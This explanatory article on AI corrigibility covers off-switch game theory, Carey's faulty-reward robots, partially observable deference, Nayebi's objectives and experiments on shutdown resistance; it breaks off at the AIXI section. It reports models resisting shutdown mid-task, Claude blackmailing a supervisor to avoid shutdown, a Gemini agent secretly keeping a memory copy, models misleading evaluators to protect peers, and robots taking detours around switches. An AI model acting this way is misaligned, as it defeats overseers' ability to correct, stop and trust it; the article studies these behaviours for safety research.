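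Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents a more basic objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It concerns corrigibility, which means not resisting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. Suppose an AI thinks its true goal is equally likely to be either of two things, and no single plan serves both well. If fully pursuing the right goal is worth 1 and pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, guessing is worth 0.5. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves but less effectively, which is worth 0.6, so shutting down is better than guessing. But the AI could also stay on, watch people until it is 90 per cent sure of the goal, and then pursue it, which is worth 0.9, more than shutting down.

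The AI can prefer this plan before it has learned anything, because expecting to know enough later already gives it a reason to avoid shutdown today. Hiding the evidence does not help. The AI defers only because it believes that what people do depends on its true goal, and if they do act that way, it can learn the goal by watching them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. The human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game, and they wrote that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* treats the absence of such sources as a third condition for deference, after the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability.

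Russell replied in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that staying on to observe is an action like any other. Unless the robot is certain how the human will decide, it should propose the action and let her refuse, because she might object to the robot blocking the railway or using up scarce resources. He also argued that a robot that knows her interests need not defer. If it maximises a utility function so close to hers that she gets at least 99.9 per cent of the best possible outcome, she is probably far better off than she would be without it.

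Yudkowsky accepted that an AI which had learned human values correctly would be a success. But he objected that it would not be corrigible, because if its designers had made an error in its learning rule, it would not let them correct it.

In the shutdown example, a rational human who believed that staying on was worth 0.9 would let the AI stay on. If she reaches for the switch, either she has made a mistake or she doubts that the AI will end up with the right goal. An AI that is confident in its own learning will attribute her decision to a mistake, and the limits on human error then apply. Whether it should be confident depends on whether its prior allows for what she actually wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that even a robot that knows her utility function exactly could lack a key piece of information that she has, and choose a course she knows to be disastrous.

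## The off-switch game with a wrong prior or a less informed human

In the off-switch game, the robot uses its own beliefs to calculate whether to defer to the human. If those beliefs are badly wrong, it can do the calculation perfectly and still ignore a human who is right. It can also have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational human who knows less than it does.

### A robot that is too sure

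Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 99.9 per cent chance of being good for its owner (worth +1) and a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad (worth −1). It also thinks she makes the wrong decision 1 per cent of the time. It estimates that acting at once is worth 0.998 and asking her first is worth 0.989, so it prefers not to ask.

Suppose she manages to order a shutdown anyway. By the robot's beliefs, the chance that the action is good and she stops it by mistake is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.0100. The chance that it is bad and she rightly stops it is 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.0010. So after hearing the order, the robot still thinks the action is about 91 per cent likely to be good. It expects 0.91 − 0.09 = +0.82 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores her.

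If the robot's prior is accurate, this is the right decision, because about ten in every eleven of her shutdown orders are mistakes. But suppose that actions of this kind are bad 30 per cent of the time. A robot that always acts then earns 0.4 on average, and one that always obeys her earns 0.69. The overconfident robot loses 0.29 per decision by not deferring, although it expects to gain 0.009. It does the same calculation in both cases, so it cannot tell from the calculation that its prior is wrong.

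Repeating the order may help. Each independent shutdown order divides the odds that the action is good by 99. The odds start at 999 to 1 and fall to about 10 to 1 after the first order and about 1 to 10 after the second, so this robot would obey the second order. A robot that started with a one-in-a-million chance that the action is bad would obey the fourth, and one certain that the action is good would never obey. If the robot thinks she is repeating the same misunderstanding, the orders are not independent, and the second barely changes the odds.

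The robot can misjudge the size of a harm as well as its probability. If it kept the same probabilities but valued the bad outcome at −20, it would expect −0.89 from continuing after the first order, so it would stop.

### Carey's faulty reward functions

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied robots with errors in their reward function. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. The robot starts with a formula for the human's reward that contains a number, θ, that only the human knows. At every step the human gives an order, which the robot treats as evidence about θ. Carey allowed the formula itself to be wrong, while earlier models assumed it was right.

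In his basic scenario, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the gamble is worth either 2 or −50. Nine robots in ten have the correct formula. In the tenth, a programmer made a sign error, so the robot calculates the gamble's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

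A working robot learns θ from the human's order and chooses correctly, which is worth 1.5 on average. The faulty robot takes the gamble whatever she orders, because its formula rates the gamble above the safe option for both values of θ. Even if she gives the best possible orders, the average result over all robots is −1.05, because she loses 50 when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which happens one time in twenty.

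Carey then added an off switch that works after the robot has chosen the gamble but before the gamble takes effect. For each version, he asked whether any way of giving orders would leave the human with a positive expected result. The "detour" in the table is a route to the gamble that avoids the point where the switch works.

| Version | What the faulty robot does if θ is 1 | Can the human expect a gain? |
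|---|---|---|
| No off switch | Gambles | No |
| Off switch, robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| Forced shutdown | Shuts down | Yes |
| Forced shutdown, free detour | Takes the detour | No |
| Forced shutdown, free detour, reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as working robots also do | No, exactly zero |
| Forced shutdown, detour costs 0.01, shutdown pays as much as carrying on | Shuts down | Yes |
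| Forced shutdown, detour earns 0.01, shutdown pays as much as carrying on | Takes the detour | No |

The off switch makes no difference when the robot is free to decide whether to obey it. A shutdown order can only change the robot's beliefs about θ, and under the faulty formula, carrying on is better than shutting down for either value of θ, so the robot attributes the order to human error. Hard-coding the robot to obey solves the problem as long as it cannot avoid the switch. The human can order the safe option and then a shutdown, which gives her 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. If she gives those orders only when θ is 1, and approves the gamble when θ is 0, she averages 1.45.

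The loss returns when the robot can take a detour on which the human can't press the switch. The robot prefers the detour because it carries no penalty and the robot thinks there is a small chance that she will press the switch by accident. Giving the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down removes that motive, but the working robots then shut down too and no work gets done.

The last two versions use Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, which gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This is meant to leave it with no reason to seek or avoid the switch. In Carey's simple version, a change of 0.02 in the detour's reward determines whether the human can lose 50. If the robot were exactly indifferent, its choice would be undefined. Telling it to break every tie by deferring would make it defer whenever its action could affect the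 chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

These examples show that deference can fail, but not how often it would. Carey chose the size of the loss and the share of faulty robots. If only one robot in a hundred had the sign error, the game with no off switch would be worth about +1.2 to the human, though the faulty robot would still ignore a shutdown order.

This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which guarantees a strict gain from waiting only if the robot thinks the action might be harmful. The faulty robot is quite uncertain about θ but certain that carrying on is better than shutting down, and only doubt about that would give it a reason to defer. Carey argues that for the theorem to ensure deference, the robot would have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter". Reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable,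 so engineers will use approximations, and each one could contain a bug. He adds that, with a trivial change to his examples, a wrong prior would cause the same problems, as with the robot that was 99.9 per cent sure.

A test for bad models, such as the trial period of obedience that Milli and colleagues suggested, may miss a model's error because it relies on the same model. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. The human always orders the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and from then on performs the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would pass the test and then never obey an order to shut down.

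Any safety method fails if engineers implement it badly enough, but an off switch is meant for occasions when something else has already gone wrong. If it works only when the prior and the reward formula are sound, people can't rely on it when one of those is what went wrong.

### A robot that knows more than the human

Even when its beliefs are correct and the human is perfectly rational, the robot may do better by not asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same moves and shared payoff as before but lets each player see only part of the situation, so the robot may know something relevant that the human does not.

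In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

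| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, approving is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. Over the four equally likely cases, the pair earns an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

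The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the two can do. The assistant bypasses her on legacy code because, acting rationally on what she knows, she would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works, for fear of the crash that modern code would cause.

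This could not happen in the original game, because the human knew everything relevant that the robot knew. Garber and colleagues generalize that result. They prove that always waiting is optimal for the robot if its observations add nothing to the human's, even if she does not know the full situation. If her observations add nothing to the robot's, never waiting is optimal.

The problem also disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen. In the file example, a single word, "legacy" or "modern", would be enough. She could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. So the example depends on the assistant having no way to describe the code. That is more realistic when a robot has read a million lines of code and its owner has a minute to decide, though it may seem artificial for four combinations.

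### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that the robot can defer less when the human learns more, unless she ends up knowing everything it knows, in which case it can always defer. They change the file example so that her system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B.

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
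| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. She approves on version 2.0. She refuses on versions 1.0 and 1.1 because she cannot tell them apart and approving would lose 0.75 on average. The pair earns 1 on average.

If she can see the full version number and the assistant still always asks, she refuses only on version 1.0, and the average payoff rises to 7/6. But if the assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, the average is 4/3, because the code then runs in every case except the one with a payoff of −5. Her better information makes always asking more valuable than before, but asking less often is now better still.

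Taking information away from the robot can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant decides whether to fix the bugs in someone's code. Fixing few, some or many bugs is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice programmer and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert, and all six cases are equally likely. An assistant that can distinguish all three levels does best to ask unless there are many bugs, so it asks two-thirds of the time. If it cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it does best to ask only when there are few, so it asks a third of the time.

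In theory, extra information or messages never lower the best payoff the human and robot can achieve together. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the robot more messages to send can make it defer less often, if it still can't describe everything it sees. (In their printed example, always waiting does equally well, but a small change to one payoff breaks the tie.) Giving the human fewer messages can also reduce deference. In their example of this, the robot waits for her approval in 40 per cent of cases when she can send it one of two signals before it moves, and in 20 per cent when she can't.

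All of these results assume that the players coordinate perfectly, but people may not work out what a robot's request implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who uses only her own information to decide and ignores the robot's choice to ask. The surprising results about information still hold, and telling her more can also make both players worse off. In one case the average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she learns more, so the robot would have a reason to keep her less informed.

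Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that skips a question to raise the human's own payoff can still be a concern, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. For example, she may also want to stay in control of her computer, which a robot that maximises the file payoffs ignores. They leave open whether situations like their examples are common.

It is also unclear whether training would find these optimal plans. The results apply to any learning method that finds them, but Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether the pair can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A trained robot that misses the optimum could ask more or less often than the theory predicts.

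### Writing deference into the design

Carey proposes relying less on the robot's beliefs. He suggests a small shutdown module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else the robot does, with code simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The robot must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if the prior, the reward formula or the list of actions is wrong.

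Carey's third scenario shows why the override would help, but the versions with a detour show why it is not enough. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such systems within CIRL but gave no construction or proof. Verifying the module would establish what it does with a command that reaches it, but establishing that training had produced a robot that leaves the module alone would take evidence about the rest of the system.

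In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single payoff with five objectives. In descending order of weight, the robot should wait for approval, keep the off switch working, say only true things, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The first objective gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal policy in the one-round game waits, however the players' information differs and even if the human makes mistakes.

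In the file example every payoff is between -5 and 5, so the task payoffs of two choices can never differ by more than 10. Suppose the five weights are 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1. Waiting instead of acting then gains 46 on the first objective, and the assistant always asks. Without messages, the pair gets 0.75 less on average than under the best plan. This loss disappears if the assistant can send the human a message saying what kind of code it has.

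In Nayebi's theorem, the robot defers because its designers reward it for deferring, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants, so the theorem doesn't support the original argument. Nayebi also proves that a robot can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on balance. To guarantee a benefit, he must also assume that the human switches the robot off whenever she should, given her information.

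The proof's guarantee depends on training that teaches the robot all five objectives accurately. Nayebi bounds the chance of a failure by a constant multiplied by the robot's errors in planning and in its learned objectives. With the weights above, the constant is at least about 2.3, and errors in the objectives count four times. Even a perfect planner would need a learned total that is never wrong by more than about 0.001, on a scale from −64 to 40, to keep the bound below 1 per cent. Larger weights widen the safety margins, but they also magnify any error in the learned objectives.

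Nayebi's abstract uses mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems require the error to stay within a limit in every possible history, which is harder to guarantee. An error of 100 in one history in 100,000 would add only 0.001 to the average error, and that history could be the one in which somebody reaches for the switch. Ordinary testing measures averages over the cases that the testers thought to include.

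Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many rounds, but his stated conditions can all hold only if the discount rate is below 1/11, so that a reward one step away counts for less than a tenth of the same reward now. The delivery robot had a discount rate of 0.9. The bound on failure also grows more than elevenfold with each extra round. Over ten rounds it multiplies the errors by more than two billion, so it is useful only if learning and planning are almost perfect.

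### Several robots at once

The original game has one robot, and a group of robots may behave differently from its members. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether robots that would each defer when the others are off will also defer together. For the group to count as deferring, they require that waiting be stable for the whole group, so that no robot could do better by changing only its own move. They also require that no robot strictly prefers acting or switching itself off in any other stable outcome.

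Deference carries over from the single-robot case if the robots' payoffs are additive. Suppose robot B has already acted. Robot A's decision then depends on how much its action would add, which is the same as if B were switched off. A therefore has as much reason to ask the human as it had alone.

Without additivity, B's action can change how uncertain A is about its own contribution. Suppose that A, acting alone, expects its action to be worth 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the human makes softmax errors with β = 0.5. The limit on β is then 1, so A asks. If B's action lowers the standard deviation of A's contribution to 0.25, the limit falls to 0.0625 and A acts without asking. Whether the whole group stops deferring depends on how B responds, but Agrawal and colleagues find several kinds of non-additive payoff for which the group does stop, and they describe the additive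 result as "knife-edge". The additive result is therefore mainly a warning. To use its positive part, a developer would have to show that each trained robot defers alone, that the robots settle on stable choices, and that their effects on people are additive, which is often false for interacting systems.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

The argument for deference still holds as a claim about what an agent expects. A robot that maximises expected utility and thinks an action might be harmful expects to gain by letting a human decide, provided that consulting her does not itself reduce utility and she chooses perfectly on information at least as good as its own. Carey's examples do not contradict that claim, and Garber and colleagues extend it to humans who don't know everything.

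The robot's prior can also matter a great deal in practice. If the robot that was 99.9 per cent sure had started with a 30 per cent chance that the action was bad, a single shutdown order would have left it only about 2 per cent confident that the action was good, and it would have stopped. Designers therefore have good reason to give a robot well-founded doubts about what people want when they can.

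But the theorem cannot guarantee that a particular robot will accept shutdown. Its designers would have to know that its prior gives enough probability to the truth, that its reward formula does not leave out the relevant uncertainty, and that the human knows or can learn whatever the robot has observed. Training does not automatically ensure any of these conditions, and a trained network may have no explicit prior to inspect. An off switch meant as a last resort has to work even when the designers were wrong about these conditions, so it cannot depend entirely on the robot's estimate of whether the human is right.

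## Experiments on shutdown and power-seeking in trained models

People who read the 2021 power-seeking theorem as a forecast expect a trained system to avoid shutdown and keep its options open under most of the goals it might have. A direct test would keep the environment fixed, vary the goal widely, and count how often the model chose shutdown. Researchers could use the environment with ten absorbing states, one of which is shutdown, and run thousands of trials, each time randomly assigning ten different rewards to the states and telling the model which state has which reward. An optimal agent would choose shutdown in about a tenth of the trials. A model that chose it in 2 per cent would be avoiding shutdown more than its goals require, and one that chose it in 30 per cent would be accepting shutdown more readily than they require.

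None of the experiments below has that design. Most give a language model one task and vary the instructions around it. They also count attempts to prevent a shutdown, not how often models keep their options open in general. The measurements of that broader behavior cited in *The Veto Variable* come from gridworlds, which are small simulated boards.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. As Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

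In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, counts anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its answers first, so its rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's. The table gives the share of runs in which each model resisted or failed to comply.

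| Model | No advance instruction about shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown comes before the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| o3 | 88–95% | 2% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 88–95% | 72% | 67%, or 2% with the strongest wording |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 16% | 0% |

The zero for o3 in the last column comes from 500 runs with Google DeepMind's wording. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well when the team tried them in its own environment. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate for that exact prompt could still be about 0.3 per cent, and with none in 500, about 0.6 per cent.

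Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions caused the resistance. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and shutting down would prevent that. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In some failures, the model misunderstood how to comply and stopped acting instead of making the request that triggered the shutdown. The final prompt corrected this misunderstanding and also stated which instruction took priority, so the fall from 16 per cent to zero doesn't measure the effect of stating the priority alone.

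Two other tests support this explanation. In one, the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should have triggered any strong drive to survive. In the other, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs of each test, and o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini complied in all of their runs.

Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for failures in the version with the advance warning, though. A builder told to finish a wall, but to leave the site if the alarm sounds, would usually know what to do when it sounds. Gemini may instead have been unsure whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Its reasoning raised that possibility in 89 per cent of its failures in that version, compared with 33 per cent of its failures when it had no warning. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle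 may treat the shutdown as an obstacle it is meant to overcome.

### Finishing the task or staying alive

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is itself an example of instrumental convergence, not an alternative explanation. In the commenter's view, a model that resists because it could not otherwise finish the maths is doing what Omohundro's chess robot does, and clear instructions stop it only because current models give even higher priority to following instructions. The commenter added that users can't write an instruction against every harmful means to an end, and expected training on longer tasks to strengthen instrumental reasoning.

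A reply distinguished two tendencies. A model with the narrow tendency resists shutdown because of the task it is doing. A model with the general tendency tries to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, because of its training. The narrow tendency is enough to explain the maths results, which showed resistance during the task and compliance afterwards. A mild general tendency could still exist without showing up, because a clear order might outweigh it.

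This disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what we should expect from other systems. If only the narrow tendency exists, an agent with a short task and a clear stopping rule should be easy to switch off, but one with an endless task, such as keeping a company's servers running, would always have a reason to resist.

### Blackmail and the influence of fiction

In one version of Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", described by Thorstad, Claude 4 could read fictional company emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a report by TechCrunch, said that they also often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm, and behaved worse when they concluded that the situation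 was real. So the instructions seem to have worked less reliably here than in the maths experiment.

A later study by Google DeepMind, published in March 2026, attributed such results mainly to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without that language, scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). The researchers added that businesses almost never write such prompts. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt sharply raised rates of scheming, to between 74 and 81 per cent in four models (two sizes of Qwen3, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). This is one of the few experiments to vary the goal, but it compared having such a goal with not having one, and it measured scheming in general instead of shutdown avoidance.

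In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic favour the explanation that safety training left a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned from its original training text. They consider this more likely than two alternatives, that training for good behaviour accidentally rewarded blackmail or that other training generalised badly. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with almost no examples of an agent using tools. They suggest that in the blackmail test the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

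They tested this by changing the training data. One model blackmailed in 65 per cent of runs. Further training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, they trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very like the tests. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

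These results show that training text can change how a model responds to a threat of shutdown. They are weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, since a fix can work without reversing the original cause. Anthropic said in a post on X, quoted by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, that it believes the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Testing that directly would require training a model from scratch without such text and checking whether it still blackmails.

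A low score on the blackmail test can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 per cent.

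### The same decision from two roles

A model's stated reasons may not reveal its motives, so Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent decisions. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which someone must decide whether to replace a deployed AI system with a candidate that scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model argued for keeping the deployed system when playing that system, and for replacing it when playing the candidate.

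The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, so the lower rates mean little on their own. But such a model would argue against its own role just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues report that the tested models did this extremely rarely.

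Clear instructions also reduced the effect here, but did not always remove it. With an instruction to accept replacement, Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent. In a version of the same model that reasons at length before answering, the rate fell from 33.2 to 3.2 per cent. The reasoning version's rate also fell, to 19.7 per cent, when it was told that it was being evaluated. This could mean that awareness of a test improves its behaviour, but its rate varied so much between repeated runs (a standard deviation of about 15 points) that chance could explain the drop.

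"Self-preservation" may be too strong a term for this behavior. A model that argued for keeping the deployed system when assigned that role would argue for replacing it when assigned the candidate's role, so it favored its assigned role rather than its own weights. Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge as outsiders. These decisions generally matched the ones models made as the candidate, and in the models with the highest self-preservation rates, the decisions made in the deployed role were the ones that differed. But when the two systems were almost equally good, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b mostly made the same decisions as an outsider as it did in the deployed role. In those cases, it may have overstated the candidate's merits when playing the candidate.

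Very low rates can also be a problem. In a separate test with real benchmark scores, Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including those with worse scores, in 51 to 100 per cent of trials. An owner would want a system to accept shutdown, but not to recommend an inferior replacement.

### Protecting other models

One set of results is hard to explain by a drive to finish the task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and her colleagues asked eight models to evaluate another AI or manage its files in a fictional company, where doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. The models had information about their past dealings with this "peer", but no instruction to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it anyway, for example by giving misleading assessments or interfering with the shutdown. Kahn reports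 that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1 per cent of trials when alone and 31 per cent when a peer was present.

Protecting the peer meant doing the assigned job badly, so it was not a means to that job. Song told Kahn that her prompts did not stress the goal's importance, so the explanation from Google DeepMind's March study does not obviously apply. The paper suggests role-playing, patterns in training text, an overextended idea of harm, or a real motive to preserve AI systems as possible explanations, and Song said her team does not know which is right. Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior best fits an overextended idea of harm, since it openly refused to help and called the peer's shutdown unethical.

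Lynch and colleagues tested 14 newer models by searching simulated workplaces for serious misbehaviour. In one scenario, a Gemini agent had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. It tried to preserve its memory anyway, and when the operator objected, it secretly kept a copy. This shows that a clear instruction is not always enough, but one transcript can't show how often this happens. When the researchers estimated rates for other scenarios, they used 20 runs per model. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 16 per cent. They also warn that they developed each scenario by trying it on particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that would provoke it.

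### What this means for the theorem

None of these experiments tests the claim that trained models resemble optimal agents with randomly drawn goals. Experiments can test that claim, which goes beyond the 2021 theorem, but they can't test the theorem itself.

Suppose a model in the maths experiment assigns a value of 1 to finishing the problems and w to obeying the shutdown message. Resisting is optimal if w is 0.5, and shutting down is optimal if w is 2. A prompt that puts shutdown first plausibly raises w, so a perfectly optimal agent could resist in every run under one prompt and comply in every run under the other. The theorem predicts neither result, because it only counts how many permutations of the two values make each outcome best. With only two outcomes, each is best in half of the permutations, so the count does not even favour resistance.

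A model may resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to optimality, such as imitating a story, and this would not confirm the theorem even if it happened in 99 per cent of runs. A model that always complies doesn't refute the theorem either, because its goals may be among those that favour shutdown, or it may be a poor optimiser. The goals were also not drawn at random, since developers train models to follow instructions and the researchers who wrote these prompts were often looking for failures.

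The maths experiment is more relevant to Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem, which assumes that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Rewording the prompt raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 per cent, so instructions can redirect it for at least this one choice. This supports a premise of the theorem but not its conclusion.

### Where researchers disagree

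In simulations, several widely used models have interfered with shutdown without being asked to. Changing the wording of a prompt or how a model is trained can change the rate of interference by tens of percentage points. These experiments cannot be used to estimate how often models interfere with shutdown in ordinary use.

Researchers disagree about how worrying this resistance is. Google DeepMind mainly sees a risk of accidents, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intends. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that the evidence shows they would do so when their actions threatened a catastrophe. He notes that the experiment used a single maths task, that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer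 instructions came from Grok 4. His last point is fair, but o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs under the original instructions, and few users will think to tell a model that shutdown comes before its work.

They also disagree about whether any general drive for self-preservation exists. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether leading models internally represent shutdown as a cost. More prompts of the same kind are unlikely to settle this, because a prompt that gives the model a goal also gives it a reason to finish it. A better experiment would use further training to give copies of one model many different lasting goals, then test how each copy responds to shutdown when it has no task to finish.

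## AIXI: an optimal agent defined outside its own world

The overconfident robots in the off-switch game went wrong because their priors gave the truth too little weight, or none. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent, AIXI, that seems to avoid this mistake. It starts by giving some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, revises those probabilities after each observation, and plans perfectly. No computer can run AIXI, but its supporters still treat it as a formal standard for general intelligence. Some arguments about dangerous AI also start from agents like it. In one, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward.

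### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ from its environment, consisting of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. An environment, written ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history of actions and percepts. Unlike in an MDP, this probability can depend on the entire history. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, or at least approximate from below more and more closely as it runs.

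Each environment starts with the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. One extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple environments without excluding complicated ones. Ray Solomonoff had proposed weights of this kind in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Averaging the environments by weight gives the mixture

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

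The sum runs over all environments, and ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability that ν produces those percepts if the agent takes those actions. After each percept, AIXI applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then dividing by the probability the mixture assigned to it.

An AIXI with a lifetime of m steps then chooses its action at step t by the formula

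arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

Each Σ sums over the possible percepts at one step, each max selects the best action at a later step, and the arg max selects the present action that maximizes the whole expression. Later actions can depend on earlier percepts, so AIXI's plans allow for what it will learn.

A toy version has only two environments, each with two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. In environment S, which takes a 3-bit program to describe, the right lever gives 0. In environment C, which takes 5 bits, the right lever gives 1. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent starts out 80 per cent confident in S. The table shows the total reward over a lifetime of five steps.

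| Plan | In S | In C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Try right once, then keep to the better lever | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The agent tries the right lever, although it expects to lose 0.3 on that pull, because the information is worth 0.4 on average over the remaining four steps. In a lifetime of four steps the two plans tie, and in a lifetime of three the agent never tries the right lever. If the program for C were ten bits longer than the one for S, the odds against C would be 1,024 to 1, and exploring would be worthwhile only in a lifetime of more than 1,024 steps.

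One pull of the right lever is enough to confirm or rule out C because the rewards here are certain. If the right lever in C gave a reward of 1 only half the time, a first reward of 0 would lower the probability of C from 20 to about 11 per cent.

### The claim that AIXI is optimal
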